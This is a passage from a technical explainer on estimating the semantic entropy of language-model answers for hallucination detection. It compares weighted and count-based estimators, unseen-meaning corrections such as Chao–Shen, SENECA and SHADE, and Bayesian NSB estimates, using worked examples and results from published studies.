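The AUROC rises in all twelve comparisons. On CoQA and TriviaQA the gain is between 0.014 and 0.027. On TruthfulQA it is at least 0.27, and the original score does worse than chance there for three of the four models. (For the smallest model, a fuller table in the paper's appendix gives 0.860 in place of 0.846.)

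Class weighting may not be responsible for all of this gain. The new version also removes duplicates, which the original sum keeps. In addition, Aichberger and colleagues take the logarithm of the unnormalised class totals and normalise only the factor in front of it, because this improved their results. If $Z$ is the sum of all the unnormalised totals, the score is

$$-\sum_c \hat p(c) \log\big(Z\,\hat p(c)\big) = -\sum_c \hat p(c)\log \hat p(c) \;-\; \log Z.$$

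The first term is the plug-in entropy. The second rises as the sampled strings become less probable, whether or not they differ in meaning. In the example with 60 wordings, using raw probabilities and removing duplicates, the first term is 0.39 and the second is 0.78, so most of the score would come from the second. The experiment supports using the whole revised score to detect wrong answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weighting the classes.

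The TruthfulQA figures also depend on the grading, which counted an answer as correct only if its word overlap with a true reference answer exceeded its overlap with a false one by at least 0.5. AUROCs near 0.85 are probably specific to this setup, since *The Confidence Manifold* found a far lower AUROC on the same questions.

### Less variance, more bias

Aichberger and colleagues also compared two estimates of a class's probability, the sum over distinct strings and the count, on an invented distribution whose true probabilities they knew. Its four strings have probabilities 0.15, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. The first two form a class with probability 0.25, and the other two form a class with probability 0.75. Over 200 simulated runs, the sum had more bias than the count in small samples, but the sum's variance fell much faster as the sample grew.

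For the smaller class, the bias and standard deviation of each estimate can be calculated exactly. With ten answers, the count is right on average and has a standard deviation of 0.137. The unnormalised sum over distinct strings is too low by 0.064 on average, because some samples miss one or both of the strings, but its standard deviation is only 0.074. Its mean squared error is therefore about half that of the count.

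This distribution suits the weighted sum because it has only four strings, and a sample of ten answers usually includes most of them. Aichberger and colleagues recommend the sum only when the sample contains strings of very high probability. The 60 wordings of meaning A do not meet that condition.

The trade-off also applies to the entropy. Take the earlier question with two meanings, at probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and suppose each has a single wording. When both appear among ten answers, the sum over distinct strings gives the exact entropy. When only one appears, which happens in 35% of samples, the sum gives zero because it leaves out the other meaning. The average estimate is 0.21 nats against a true value of 0.33, a bias of about −0.11, compared with −0.06 for the count-based estimate. The typical error of the sum is still slightly smaller, at 0.19 nats against 0.22.

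### How close the two estimates are in practice

With real models, the weighted and count-based estimates are often nearly the same. McCabe and colleagues compared the two sets of class probabilities for their five models on four question sets, with ten answers per question. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence was below 0.01 in 17 of the 20 combinations, and the largest value was 0.018, for Llama-3.1 on BioASQ.

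They also report the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. Its average ranged from 0.001 to 0.053. Moving one of ten answers to another class changes the count-based distribution by 0.1 on this measure, so the average difference between the methods is at most about half an answer.

Both estimates also fell short of the reference value from 100 answers by similar amounts, as expected, since neither allows for missing meanings. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven methods by how well they detect wrong answers, and the weighted and count-based estimates had the same 95% interval, from seventh to eleventh place. They note that Farquhar and colleagues also found little difference in AUROC between the two.

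The close agreement between the two methods is surprising after the paraphrase example, where the estimates for A were 0.60 and 0.04. Some of the agreement comes from questions on which all ten answers agree, because both methods then give one class a probability of one. Such questions can't explain the results on BioASQ, where the count-based estimate has typical errors of 1.3 to 1.4 nats, which require widespread disagreement among the answers to many questions. The average distance between the two distributions on BioASQ is still only 0.011 to 0.053.

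Short answers do not convincingly explain the close agreement either. McCabe and colleagues followed earlier work in prompting for a brief but complete sentence, and even one-word answers would not produce such close agreement with raw probabilities. Suppose two one-word answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. With duplicates kept, the weighted share of the first tends to 0.36/0.52, or 0.69, which is 0.09 too high. With duplicates removed, the weighted shares are exact once both answers have appeared, but a share estimated by counting ten answers is off by 0.12 on average. Whole sentences would usually differ more. If ten answers split evenly between two meanings and the answers with one meaning each contain an extra token with probability 0.5, that meaning's raw weight falls from a half to a third.

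Length normalisation fits the results better. The ratio of 1.2 between the July and August sentences turns an even split into 0.55 to 0.45. That distance of 0.05 is at the top of the range that McCabe and colleagues observed. They don't say whether they normalised for length, and one of their cases suggests that the weights were not always roughly equal. For a question in their POTATO set, 100 answers from Gemma-3 contained two meanings, but the weighted entropy was below 0.005 nats. Even a single answer with the rarer meaning would give a count-based entropy of 0.056 nats. For the weighted entropy to be below 0.005, that answer's weight had to be less than about 6% of a typical answer's. Length-normalised weights can differ that much for answers of one or two tokens, but hardly for full sentences.

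Length normalisation is therefore the most likely explanation for the overall agreement, though it is unproven. If it is correct, the comparison shows that nearly equal weights give about the same results as counts, but it does not show whether raw probabilities would improve the estimate. The reference value from 100 answers in the previous section would also be close to the value that plain counts of those answers give.

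### When log-probabilities are worth having

Weighting also reduces the influence of a very rare meaning that happens to be sampled, as in the POTATO case. Suppose a meaning has a probability of 0.001. It appears among ten answers about 1% of the time, and when it does, the count usually gives it a share of 0.1. The count-based score is then 0.33 nats, although the true entropy is 0.008 nats. If each meaning has a single wording, the sum over distinct strings recovers the true value. McCabe and colleagues found three questions on which Gemma-3 produced a very rare meaning within the first ten answers, and they concluded that log-probabilities help reduce its influence.

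A single very rare meaning appears for few questions, but it can badly distort the score for those questions. This matters most to an analyst who flags individual answers for review, because the count would make a nearly certain answer look uncertain.

Raw log-probabilities are most useful when answers are short and have few wordings, such as names, dates or the letter of a multiple-choice option. The analyst can check this by adding up the raw probabilities of the distinct strings. If the total is close to one, the sample contains nearly everything the model is likely to write, and the class totals are almost exact. In the paraphrase example the total is 0.46, a warning not to rely on the weighted shares. (The remainder also measures the probability of strings that have not appeared, which the next section uses.)

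The log-probabilities must come from the distribution being measured. If the analyst samples from a truncated set of tokens but uses probabilities from the full distribution, the answers' probabilities can sum to well below one even after every answer that can be sampled has appeared. If the answers are sampled from a different distribution than the one being measured, a count needs importance weights to correct for the difference, and calculating those weights also requires log-probabilities.

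For free-form sentences, counting is the better default. Raw weights depend heavily on how many ways the model can phrase each meaning, and length-normalised weights mostly give the same result as counting, but with an added dependence on wording. Li and colleagues compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that access to more of a model's internal information raised the best attainable performance but did not guarantee robust gains. An analyst who can obtain only text therefore loses little by counting, and may do better to sample more answers if resources allow, since this reduces the bias that weighting leaves in place.

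## Correcting for meanings that were never sampled

When sampling more answers is impractical, the analyst can estimate how much the sample missed and adjust the entropy for it. Ecologists have long studied how to estimate what a sample missed, which they call the unseen-species problem. For example, they catch some insects, sort them by species, and estimate how many species they didn't catch. Here, answers correspond to insects and meaning classes to species.

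The number of unseen meanings is much harder to estimate than their total probability, the missing mass. If a thousand meanings share a total probability of 0.001, ten answers will almost never include one of them, so the sample gives no information about how many there are. Most of the methods below therefore start from the missing mass.

### Estimating the missing mass from singletons

Suppose the analyst sets aside one of the $n$ answers at random and checks whether its meaning appears among the other $n-1$. If $f_1$ meanings appear exactly once in the full sample, the probability that it does not is $f_1/n$. Because the answer set aside was drawn independently of the others, $f_1/n$ estimates the probability that a new answer has a new meaning. This is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

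The argument uses a sample of $n-1$ answers, so the estimate is slightly too high for $n$. A class with probability $p_c$ is absent from $n$ answers with probability $(1-p_c)^n$, which gives

$$E[\text{missing mass}] = \sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^n, \qquad E\!\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^{n-1}.$$

For ten answers drawn from the worked example's six-meaning distribution, the first sum is 0.152 and the second is 0.168. McCabe and Huang cite a proof that the two sums never differ by more than $1/n$.

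The estimate varies a good deal between samples. For this distribution, its standard deviation is 0.11, about two-thirds of its average. The sample with counts 6, 2, 1 and 1 has two singletons, so the estimated missing mass is 0.20 and the estimated coverage is 0.80. The true values are 0.10 and 0.90.

### The Chao–Shen estimator

Chao and Shen turned this estimate of coverage into an estimate of entropy in 2003. Their method makes two changes to the plug-in formula. It first multiplies every observed share by the estimated coverage $\hat C = 1 - f_1/n$, which leaves room for the meanings that did not appear. It then divides each class's contribution by the probability that a class of that size would appear in the sample at all:

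$$\widehat{SE}_{\text{CS}} = -\sum_{c} \frac{\hat C \hat p_c \,\log(\hat C \hat p_c)}{1-(1-\hat C \hat p_c)^n}.$$

The division is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard method from survey sampling. If a class appears in half of all samples, doubling its contribution whenever it appears gives the right average. The estimate would be exactly unbiased if the formula used the true class probabilities.

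For the sample in the worked example, the calculation is as follows.

| Class | Share | Share × 0.8 | Contribution (nats) | Chance of appearing in ten answers | Contribution after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.352 | 0.999 | 0.353 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.293 | 0.825 | 0.355 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.05 | | 1.42 |

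The corrected estimate is 1.42 nats, against 1.09 for the plain count and a true value of 1.43.

Such a close match is luck. If one of the six A answers had meant E instead, the counts would have been 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the estimate 1.81. If the single D answer had meant C, the counts would have been 6, 2 and 2, and the estimate 1.03. The plain count gives 1.36 and 0.95 for these two samples, so changing one answer moves it about half as much.

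The last column of the table also shows that all four classes contribute nearly the same amount, although their shares differ by a factor of six. This is an effect of the small sample. With ten answers, any class whose scaled share lies between 0.05 and 0.5 contributes between 0.35 and 0.37 nats. Unless one class dominates or nearly all the answers differ, the Chao–Shen estimate is therefore close to 0.36 times the number of classes in the sample, and the coverage estimate has little influence on it.

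### Where the correction fails

With no singletons, the estimated coverage is 1 and the shares don't change. Only the division then affects the estimate, raising it from 0.95 to 1.03 for counts of 6, 2 and 2. If all ten answers agree, the estimate is zero, as with the plain count.

At the other extreme, if all ten answers differ, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so software needs a convention for this case. The library McCabe and Huang used counts nine singletons instead of ten, which sets the missing mass to 0.9. The result is 4.82 nats, more than twice the plug-in maximum of 2.30. An analyst who reports a Chao–Shen value should check how the code handles this case, because the result comes almost entirely from the convention rather than the data.

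The correction can also be far too large. Suppose a model gives one meaning with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01, so the true entropy is 0.06 nats. About 9% of samples of ten contain the rare meaning exactly once. For those samples, the plain count gives 0.33 nats, which is already too high, and the Chao–Shen estimate is 0.53 nats. The correction raises the estimate because a meaning that appears only once suggests that others were missed, but here there are no others.

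The estimator has low bias on this question, with a mean over all samples of 0.050 nats against a true value of 0.056. But it returns zero in 90% of samples and more than 0.5 in nearly all the rest, so the low bias is of little use to someone who has only one sample for each question.

No adjustment of the formula can fix this, because very different distributions can produce the same counts. Consider a second model that gives one meaning with probability 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over a thousand meanings. Its true entropy is 1.02 nats, but ten samples from it also have counts of nine and one 39% of the time. In those cases, the estimate of 0.53 is about half the true value.

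### Counting meanings with a graph

McCabe and colleagues try to improve on Chao–Shen by bringing in information that the counts leave out, namely how strongly the answers entail each other. They first convert the Good–Turing coverage into an estimated number of meanings. If $k$ classes appear in the sample, the estimate is

$$\hat K_{\text{GT}} = \frac{k}{\hat C} = \frac{kn}{n-f_1},$$

or 4/0.8 = 5 for the worked example, where the true number is six.

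They combine this with a second count, which they take from Lin, Trivedi and Sun. That method treats the answers as points in a graph and joins each pair by a link whose weight is the average of the two entailment probabilities, one in each direction. From the weights it builds a matrix called the normalised Laplacian, which has one eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ for each answer. The spectral count is

$$\hat K_{\text{spec}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_i).$$

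If the answers fall into groups with full entailment inside each group and none between groups, each group gives one eigenvalue of zero, which adds one to the sum. The other eigenvalues are at least one and add nothing, so the sum equals the number of groups. Partial entailment gives a fractional count. For example, two answers joined by a link of weight 0.5 count as 1.33 meanings if each also has a link of weight 1 to itself.

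The hybrid count is the larger of the Good–Turing and spectral counts, except that it is the spectral count when every answer is a singleton. The hybrid entropy estimate is the Chao–Shen formula with $k/\hat K$ in place of $\hat C$. When the hybrid uses the Good–Turing count, $k/\hat K$ equals $\hat C$, so the hybrid and Chao–Shen estimates are identical unless the spectral count is larger or every answer is a singleton.

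The hybrid estimate is useful when all the answers fall into one class, because it can still be above zero. Suppose ten answers fall into one class, but the average entailment probability between any two of them is only 0.9. The spectral count is then 1.10 and the hybrid estimate is 0.09 nats, while the count and Chao–Shen estimates are both zero. The 0.09 nats could reflect real differences in meaning or just an unsure classifier.

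The exception for singletons is harder to defend. Each eigenvalue adds at most one to the spectral count, so the count can't exceed the number of answers. When ten answers all differ in meaning, the hybrid therefore assumes that at most ten meanings exist, even though ten answers can't provide stronger evidence of unseen meanings. The division in the Chao–Shen formula still raises the entropy estimate to about 3.5 nats.

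McCabe and colleagues compared the three estimators using ten answers and the same models, question sets and reference values as before. The hybrid had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The errors below are averaged over the five models.

| Question set | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
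| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid removes between a third and three-fifths of the plug-in estimator's error, but the remaining error is still large, typically nearly 0.9 nats on BioASQ. The reference values are probably too low, so an estimator that is closer to the truth may score worse in this comparison.

On average, the hybrid estimate was below the reference for every model except Gemma-3, for which it was slightly too high. The excess occurred only on POTATO and came from the three questions mentioned earlier that have a very rare meaning. This is the same overcorrection as in the 0.99 and 0.01 example, but in real data. It disappeared when McCabe and colleagues left out questions with a reference entropy below 0.005.

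### Share of meanings and share of probability

Converting coverage to a number of meanings mixes two quantities. McCabe and colleagues define coverage as the share of all meanings that appear in the sample, but Good–Turing estimates the total probability of those meanings. The two are equal only if the unseen meanings are as probable on average as the seen ones. Unseen meanings are usually rarer, which makes the share of meanings smaller than their total probability.

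This matters most to someone who reports the number of meanings as a result. In the worked example, even using the exact coverage of 0.90 gives an estimate of 4/0.90, or 4.4 meanings, when there are six. For the model with one common meaning and a thousand rare ones, a sample with nine answers of the common meaning and one of a rare meaning gives an estimate of 2.2, when there are 1,001. $\hat K_{\text{GT}}$ is better read as a lower estimate, or as the number of meanings there would be if all were about equally likely.

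The mismatch often doesn't affect the entropy estimate. The Chao–Shen formula uses the share of probability, and the hybrid recovers exactly that when it divides $k$ by $k/\hat C$. An error arises only if $\hat K$ comes from another source, such as the spectral count, and even then it may be small. In the worked example, scaling by the share of meanings gives 1.45 nats, close to the 1.40 from scaling by the share of probability, because each class contributes nearly the same amount either way.

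### The soft hybrid

*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, April 2026) introduces SHADE, a variant of the hybrid that blends the two counts instead of choosing one. It estimates the missing mass from both the singletons and the $f_2$ classes that appear exactly twice. For ten answers, the formula comes to $0.058 f_1 + 0.082 f_2$. It gives 0.20 for the worked example, the same as Good–Turing, and 0.58 when all ten answers differ, so it remains usable even then.

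SHADE replaces the spectral count with $\sum_i e^{-\beta\lambda_i}$, which also counts separate groups of answers but lets the larger eigenvalues add a little. If the estimated coverage $\hat C$ is above a threshold, SHADE averages $k/\hat C$ with this sum, using $\hat C$ as the weight on $k/\hat C$. The result is the number of observed classes, $k$, plus the missing mass times the sum. Below the threshold, SHADE uses a smooth version of the maximum of the two counts. Its constants, including $\beta$ and the threshold, are tuned on development data.

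The last step adds $(k-1)/2n$ to the result. Pan and colleagues write in the text that they subtract this term, but their equation adds it. The term is the Miller–Madow correction, which was derived for an entropy in nats. They add it to a count of meanings without explaining why it should apply there. With four classes among ten answers, it adds only 0.15.

Pan and colleagues tested the estimated number of meanings against the number found in 100 answers, using four models and five question sets.

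| Average error in the number of meanings | 5 answers | 10 answers | 25 answers | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed classes only | 4.18 | 3.65 | 2.66 | 1.54 |
| Good–Turing | 3.66 | 3.30 | 2.50 | 1.43 |
| Good–Turing with spectral count | 3.52 | 3.06 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| SHADE | 2.86 | 3.01 | 2.05 | 1.14 |

SHADE has the lowest error at every sample size, but with ten answers its error is only 0.05 meanings lower than the simpler hybrid's. Its error is higher with ten answers than with five, which Pan and colleagues attribute to pooling very different questions. They did not measure the error of the resulting entropy estimates, so there is no evidence yet that SHADE estimates entropy better than the hybrid.

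### SENECA: a missing mass consistent with itself

Good–Turing uses only the number of singletons, whereas SENECA, the method of McCabe and Huang, uses the counts of all the sampled classes. It first splits the expected missing mass, $\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^n$, into a sum over the classes in the sample and a sum over the rest.

Suppose for a moment that the missing mass is $m$. The observed classes then have a total probability of $1-m$, so SENECA multiplies each observed share by $1-m$. The unseen meanings have a total probability of $m$, which SENECA divides equally among an estimated number $\nu$ of them. Putting these values into the formula gives the missing mass that one would expect. SENECA chooses the $m$ for which the expected value equals the assumed one:

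$$m = (1-m)\sum_{c} \hat p_c\big(1-(1-m)\hat p_c\big)^n + m\Big(1-\frac{m}{\nu}\Big)^n.$$

It then uses $1-m$ as the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula. McCabe and Huang prove that the equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1 if $\nu$ is between certain limits, which are 1 and 32.4 for ten answers. Their code forces $\nu$ into this range.

The method still needs an estimate of the number of meanings. McCabe and Huang use a fairly complex estimate but report that simpler ones give about the same accuracy. One of these, a version of Chao1, a formula from ecology, estimates the number of unseen meanings as $f_1(f_1-1)/(2(f_2+1))$. For the counts 6, 2, 1 and 1 this is 0.5, which the lower limit raises to 1. The solution is then $m = 0.13$, closer to the true missing mass of 0.10 than the Good–Turing value of 0.20.

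The next table compares entropy estimates, in nats, for several samples of ten. We assume that the entailment model gives only probabilities of zero or one and that SENECA uses Chao1.

| Counts in the sample | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid | SENECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 6, 2, 2 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 1.09 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
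| 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.36 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.79 |
| Ten singletons | 2.30 | Undefined | 3.54 | 4.23 |

The three corrections give nearly the same entropy unless most of the answers differ in meaning. SENECA estimates some missing mass even when there are no singletons, as in the third row, but this hardly changes the entropy. When nine answers share a meaning and one differs, SENECA overcorrects almost as much as Chao–Shen. All three leave the estimate at zero when all ten answers agree.

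### SENECA against its rivals

McCabe and Huang simulated 72 distributions from eight families, each with nine numbers of meanings between 2 and 50. They drew 1,000 samples of ten from each distribution. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error, in nats) for three of the families. In a Zipf distribution with exponent 1.5, the probability of the meaning ranked $r$ is proportional to $1/r^{1.5}$, so a few meanings dominate. The James–Stein estimator pulls the observed shares towards equality before computing the entropy.

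| Family | Number of meanings | Plug-in | James–Stein | Chao–Shen | SENECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2–10 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Equally likely | 20–50 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Zipf, exponent 1 | 2–10 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Zipf, exponent 1 | 20–50 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Zipf, exponent 1.5 | 2–10 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Zipf, exponent 1.5 | 20–50 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

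With 20 or more meanings, SENECA had the lowest average error in all eight families. With ten or fewer, it performed about as well as Chao–Shen, and James–Stein was often slightly better than both. McCabe and Huang's main argument for a method that does reasonably well in both cases is that an analyst rarely knows in advance which one applies.

SENECA's advantage over Chao–Shen is largest when all meanings are equally likely and nearly vanishes for the steepest distribution, as one would expect from a method that treats the unseen meanings as equally likely. McCabe and Huang point out that SENECA still came first on the steep distribution, where this assumption is plainly false, but it beat Chao–Shen by only 0.01 nats. If a model usually has one dominant answer and a thin tail of others, the choice between the two methods probably matters little.

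They also separated each error into bias and variance. When there were more meanings than answers, the estimators with the least bias, such as Chao–Shen, tended to have the most variance, while the plug-in estimate had more bias and less variance. SENECA's bias and variance were both low or moderate. Repeating the simulations with 20 answers and up to 100 meanings gave similar results, except that Chao–Shen was slightly ahead for the Zipf distribution with exponent 1.

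McCabe and Huang also tested on real data. They treated each of 58 collections of tropical insects as a complete population, so its entropy was known, and drew samples of 10 to 50 insects from it. SENECA ranked first overall, followed by Chao–Shen and a related method that also uses the classes seen twice. No comparable test exists for language models.

### What token probabilities add

An analyst who has log-probabilities can calculate the missing mass of strings exactly. It is the remainder mentioned earlier, one minus the total probability of the distinct strings in the sample.

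*On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) shows that this works only with the right string probabilities. In its example, a model has probability 0.8 of starting its answer with "vatican". It then stops with probability 0.6 or adds "city" with probability 0.4. The complete answers "vatican" and "vatican city" therefore have probabilities 0.48 and 0.32, which leaves 0.20 for all other strings.

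Many implementations leave out the final token, which marks the end of the answer. The probability recorded for "vatican" is then 0.8, which also includes every longer answer that starts with the same word. The total becomes 1.12 and the remainder is −0.12. Length normalisation increases the error, because the two values become 0.80 and 0.57 and the remainder is −0.37. The calculation therefore needs raw probabilities that include the end token.

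Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues used the remainder directly as an uncertainty score. Unlike the entropy-based scores they compared it with, it worked as well with one answer as with several. They acknowledge that it doesn't measure uncertainty among the sampled answers. For example, if a model produces only two fixed strings, with equal probability, the remainder is zero once both have been sampled, although the entropy is 0.69 nats.

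The larger difficulty is that an unseen string may express a meaning already seen, so the remainder is only an upper limit on the missing mass of meanings. In the earlier example with 60 wordings of meaning A, the remainder is 0.54, but all of it belongs to further wordings of A, and the missing mass of meanings is zero. For short answers with few wordings, the limit can be tight enough to be useful. For the model with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, if each meaning has one wording, a sample with nine answers of one meaning and one of the other has a remainder of zero, so the Chao–Shen correction is unwarranted.

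### Evidential semantic entropy

A later paper, *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026), includes the probability of unsampled answers in the entropy. The researchers object that the usual probability-weighted estimate divides by the total weight of the sampled answers, which discards the information about how much probability is missing. They use evidence theory, an extension of probability theory that can assign probability to a set of outcomes without dividing it among them.

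Their example is a question about whose coronation a march by William Walton was written for. Five sampled answers name George VI (in two spellings), "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and Edward VIII. In one scenario these strings have a total probability of 0.8, and in the other each is half as likely, for a total of 0.4. The ordinary weighted estimate is 1.07 nats in both, because the division makes the shares identical. (The paper prints a value of 2, apparently in bits, but its own probabilities give 1.55 bits.)

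The evidential method lists the possible meanings, adding one entry for "any other answer". It assigns each observed string's probability to that string's meaning and the remaining probability to the whole list, since an unseen string could express any meaning on it. It then divides any probability that could belong to several meanings equally among them. For example, it splits the probability of the vague answer "queen elizabeth" between Elizabeth II and any other Elizabeth.

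| Meaning | Probability, remainder 0.2 | Probability, remainder 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.540 | 0.370 |
| Elizabeth II | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| Another Elizabeth | 0.090 | 0.145 |
| Edward VIII | 0.140 | 0.170 |
| Any other answer | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.27 | 1.52 |

The score now rises with the remainder and, unlike the corrections based on counts, can be above zero even when all the answers agree. Asked which author created Sergeant Cuff, falcon-40b-instruct gave five answers with the same meaning, but the strings left a remainder of 0.20. Its preferred answer, Charles Dickens, was wrong. The ordinary semantic entropy was zero, while the evidential score was 0.33 nats. With five short answers per question, the evidential score separated right from wrong answers better than each of seven other methods in most of 40 combinations of model and question set.

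The score's accuracy as an estimate of semantic entropy depends on the rule that divides the remainder equally. In the example with 60 wordings, the remainder of 0.54 would be split among A, B and "any other answer", giving a score of 0.97 nats when the true entropy is 0.67. The score can also be too low, because the single entry for other answers may stand for hundreds of meanings. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues did not compare their scores with a reference value of the entropy, so the size of these errors on real models is unknown.

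They restrict the method to short answers, because long strings have such low probabilities that nearly all the probability ends up in the remainder. This can happen with short answers too. In one of their examples, where the model named the mountain peak farthest from the Earth's centre, the remainder was 0.998 and the score was 1.79 nats, the entropy of six equally likely meanings. The score therefore depended almost entirely on how many entries were on the list, and very little on how the sampled answers were divided among them.

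## Bayesian estimates and deciding when to stop sampling

The corrections for unseen meanings each return a single number, without indicating how far off it may be. A Bayesian estimate comes with a spread, which the analyst can use to decide whether to sample more answers. But the analyst has to state a prior, an assumption about the class probabilities made before seeing any answers. With only ten answers, the prior can affect the estimate more than the data does.

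### Updating a Dirichlet prior

The usual choice is a Dirichlet prior, which gives every set of probabilities for $K$ meanings a density proportional to $\prod_c p_c^{\alpha-1}$. With $\alpha = 1$, every set has the same density. A smaller $\alpha$ favours distributions in which a few meanings have most of the probability, and a larger $\alpha$ favours nearly equal probabilities.

To update the prior, the analyst adds the counts to it. Each meaning then has the parameter $a_c = \alpha + n_c$, as if the analyst had already seen $\alpha$ answers with every meaning, including those absent from the sample. Let $A = K\alpha + n$ be the sum of these parameters and $w_c = a_c/A$. The posterior mean of the entropy is

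$$E[SE] = \psi(A+1) - \sum_{c} w_c\,\psi(a_c+1),$$

where the sum runs over all $K$ meanings and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large arguments. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* also derives the second moment, from which the posterior variance simplifies to

$$\text{Var}[SE] = \frac{1}{A+1}\Big[\sum_c w_c (a_c+1)\,\psi_1(a_c+1) + \sum_c w_c\big(\psi(a_c+1)-m\big)^2\Big] - \psi_1(A+1).$$

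Here $m = \sum_c w_c\,\psi(a_c+1)$, and $\psi_1$ is the derivative of $\psi$. Standard numerical libraries include both functions.

When $\alpha = 1$, we can compute the mean using only the sums $H_j = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/j$. For the counts 6, 2, 1 and 1 and six assumed meanings, the parameters are 7, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The estimate is $H_{16} - (7H_7 + 3H_3 + 4H_2 + 2H_1)/16$, which is 3.38 − 1.98 = 1.40 nats.

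The table shows the same calculation for two values of $\alpha$ and two assumed numbers of meanings. Each entry is a mean and a standard deviation in nats. The true entropy is 1.43 nats.

| $\alpha$ | Assumed meanings | Before any answers | After the ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.55 ± 0.36 | 1.04 ± 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 2.13 ± 0.29 | 1.90 ± 0.27 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.45 ± 0.18 | 1.40 ± 0.16 |
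| 1 | 50 | 3.50 ± 0.07 | 3.42 ± 0.09 |

The same ten answers give estimates from 1.04 to 3.42 nats. The estimate of 1.40 is close to the true value mainly because its prior was already centred on 1.45. The last row is the most worrying because the ten answers moved the estimate by only 0.08 nats and left it more than 20 standard deviations from the true value.

### Why a flat prior nearly fixes the entropy

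A flat prior makes all sets of probabilities equally likely, but not all values of entropy. The entropy is a sum of $K$ small contributions, which vary almost independently under this prior, so with many meanings their random differences largely cancel. With 1,000 meanings, the entropy could be anywhere from 0 to 6.91 nats, but its mean under the flat prior is 6.49, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

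Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek show in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited* that the problem affects every fixed $\alpha$. When there are many meanings, the prior standard deviation of the entropy is at most about 0.42 nats, and it reaches this maximum when $\alpha$ is near $1/K$ and the expected entropy is about 1 nat. Until the sample is large enough to cover the distribution well, the prior dominates the estimate, and the posterior is narrow even when the estimate is wrong.

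Their remedy, now called the NSB estimator, averages over many values of $\alpha$. Each value fixes the entropy almost exactly, so a suitable mixture can spread the prior evenly over the possible entropies. The expected entropy before any data is $\psi(K\alpha+1) - \psi(\alpha+1)$, and the mixture weights each $\alpha$ by how fast this expectation changes there. After sampling, the weights become

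$$\rho(\alpha) \propto \big[K\psi_1(K\alpha+1) - \psi_1(\alpha+1)\big]\;\frac{\Gamma(K\alpha)}{\Gamma(K\alpha+n)}\prod_c \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+n_c)}{\Gamma(\alpha)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The factor in brackets is the prior weight, and the rest is the evidence, which measures how well that $\alpha$ predicts the counts.

For the counts 6, 2, 1 and 1, numerical integration gives about 1.3 nats with $K = 6$ assumed meanings and 1.5 with $K = 50$. The standard deviations are about 0.2 and 0.4, so both intervals include the true value. Changing $K$ from 6 to 50 moves the estimate by about 0.2 nats, compared with 2.0 under the flat prior.

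Code for the estimator should include the evidence. *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation* (2022) includes it, but Arora and colleagues print a formula that averages over the prior weights alone. Used as printed, that formula gives about 2.0 nats for this sample with fifty meanings.

Nemenman and colleagues tested the mixture on distributions over 1,000 outcomes. For three distributions that suited the prior, the error fell to about 10% with 30 samples. However, the estimator relies on repeats, and ten samples may contain none. On Zipf's distribution, the best-fitting $\alpha$ was about 190 after ten samples, which implies nearly equal probabilities, and about 0.1 after thirty. The high early value would be expected if the first ten samples were all different. If ten answers all differ in meaning, the evidence keeps rising with $\alpha$, and the estimate depends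 heavily on the assumed number of meanings.

### Learning the number of meanings and using string probabilities

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* fixes $\alpha$ at 0.5 and puts a prior on $K$ instead. The prior probability of each $K$ is the share of training questions that had that many meanings. For a new question, the method discards values of $K$ smaller than the number of meanings seen so far and rescales the rest. The final estimate is the average of the posterior means for each $K$. Its variance is the average of the posterior variances plus the variance of the posterior means, so it includes the uncertainty about $K$.

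This rescaling ignores some of the evidence. Ten matching answers are much more likely if a question has one meaning than if it has twenty, but the weights on $K$ are the same after ten matching answers as after one.

The method also uses the model's probabilities for the sampled strings. A meaning's probability must be at least the sum of the probabilities of its distinct sampled strings, so the researchers remove from the posterior every distribution that gives any meaning less than this minimum. No simple formula gives the mean of what remains, so they estimate it by drawing random distributions that meet the minimums and weighting each by its Dirichlet density.

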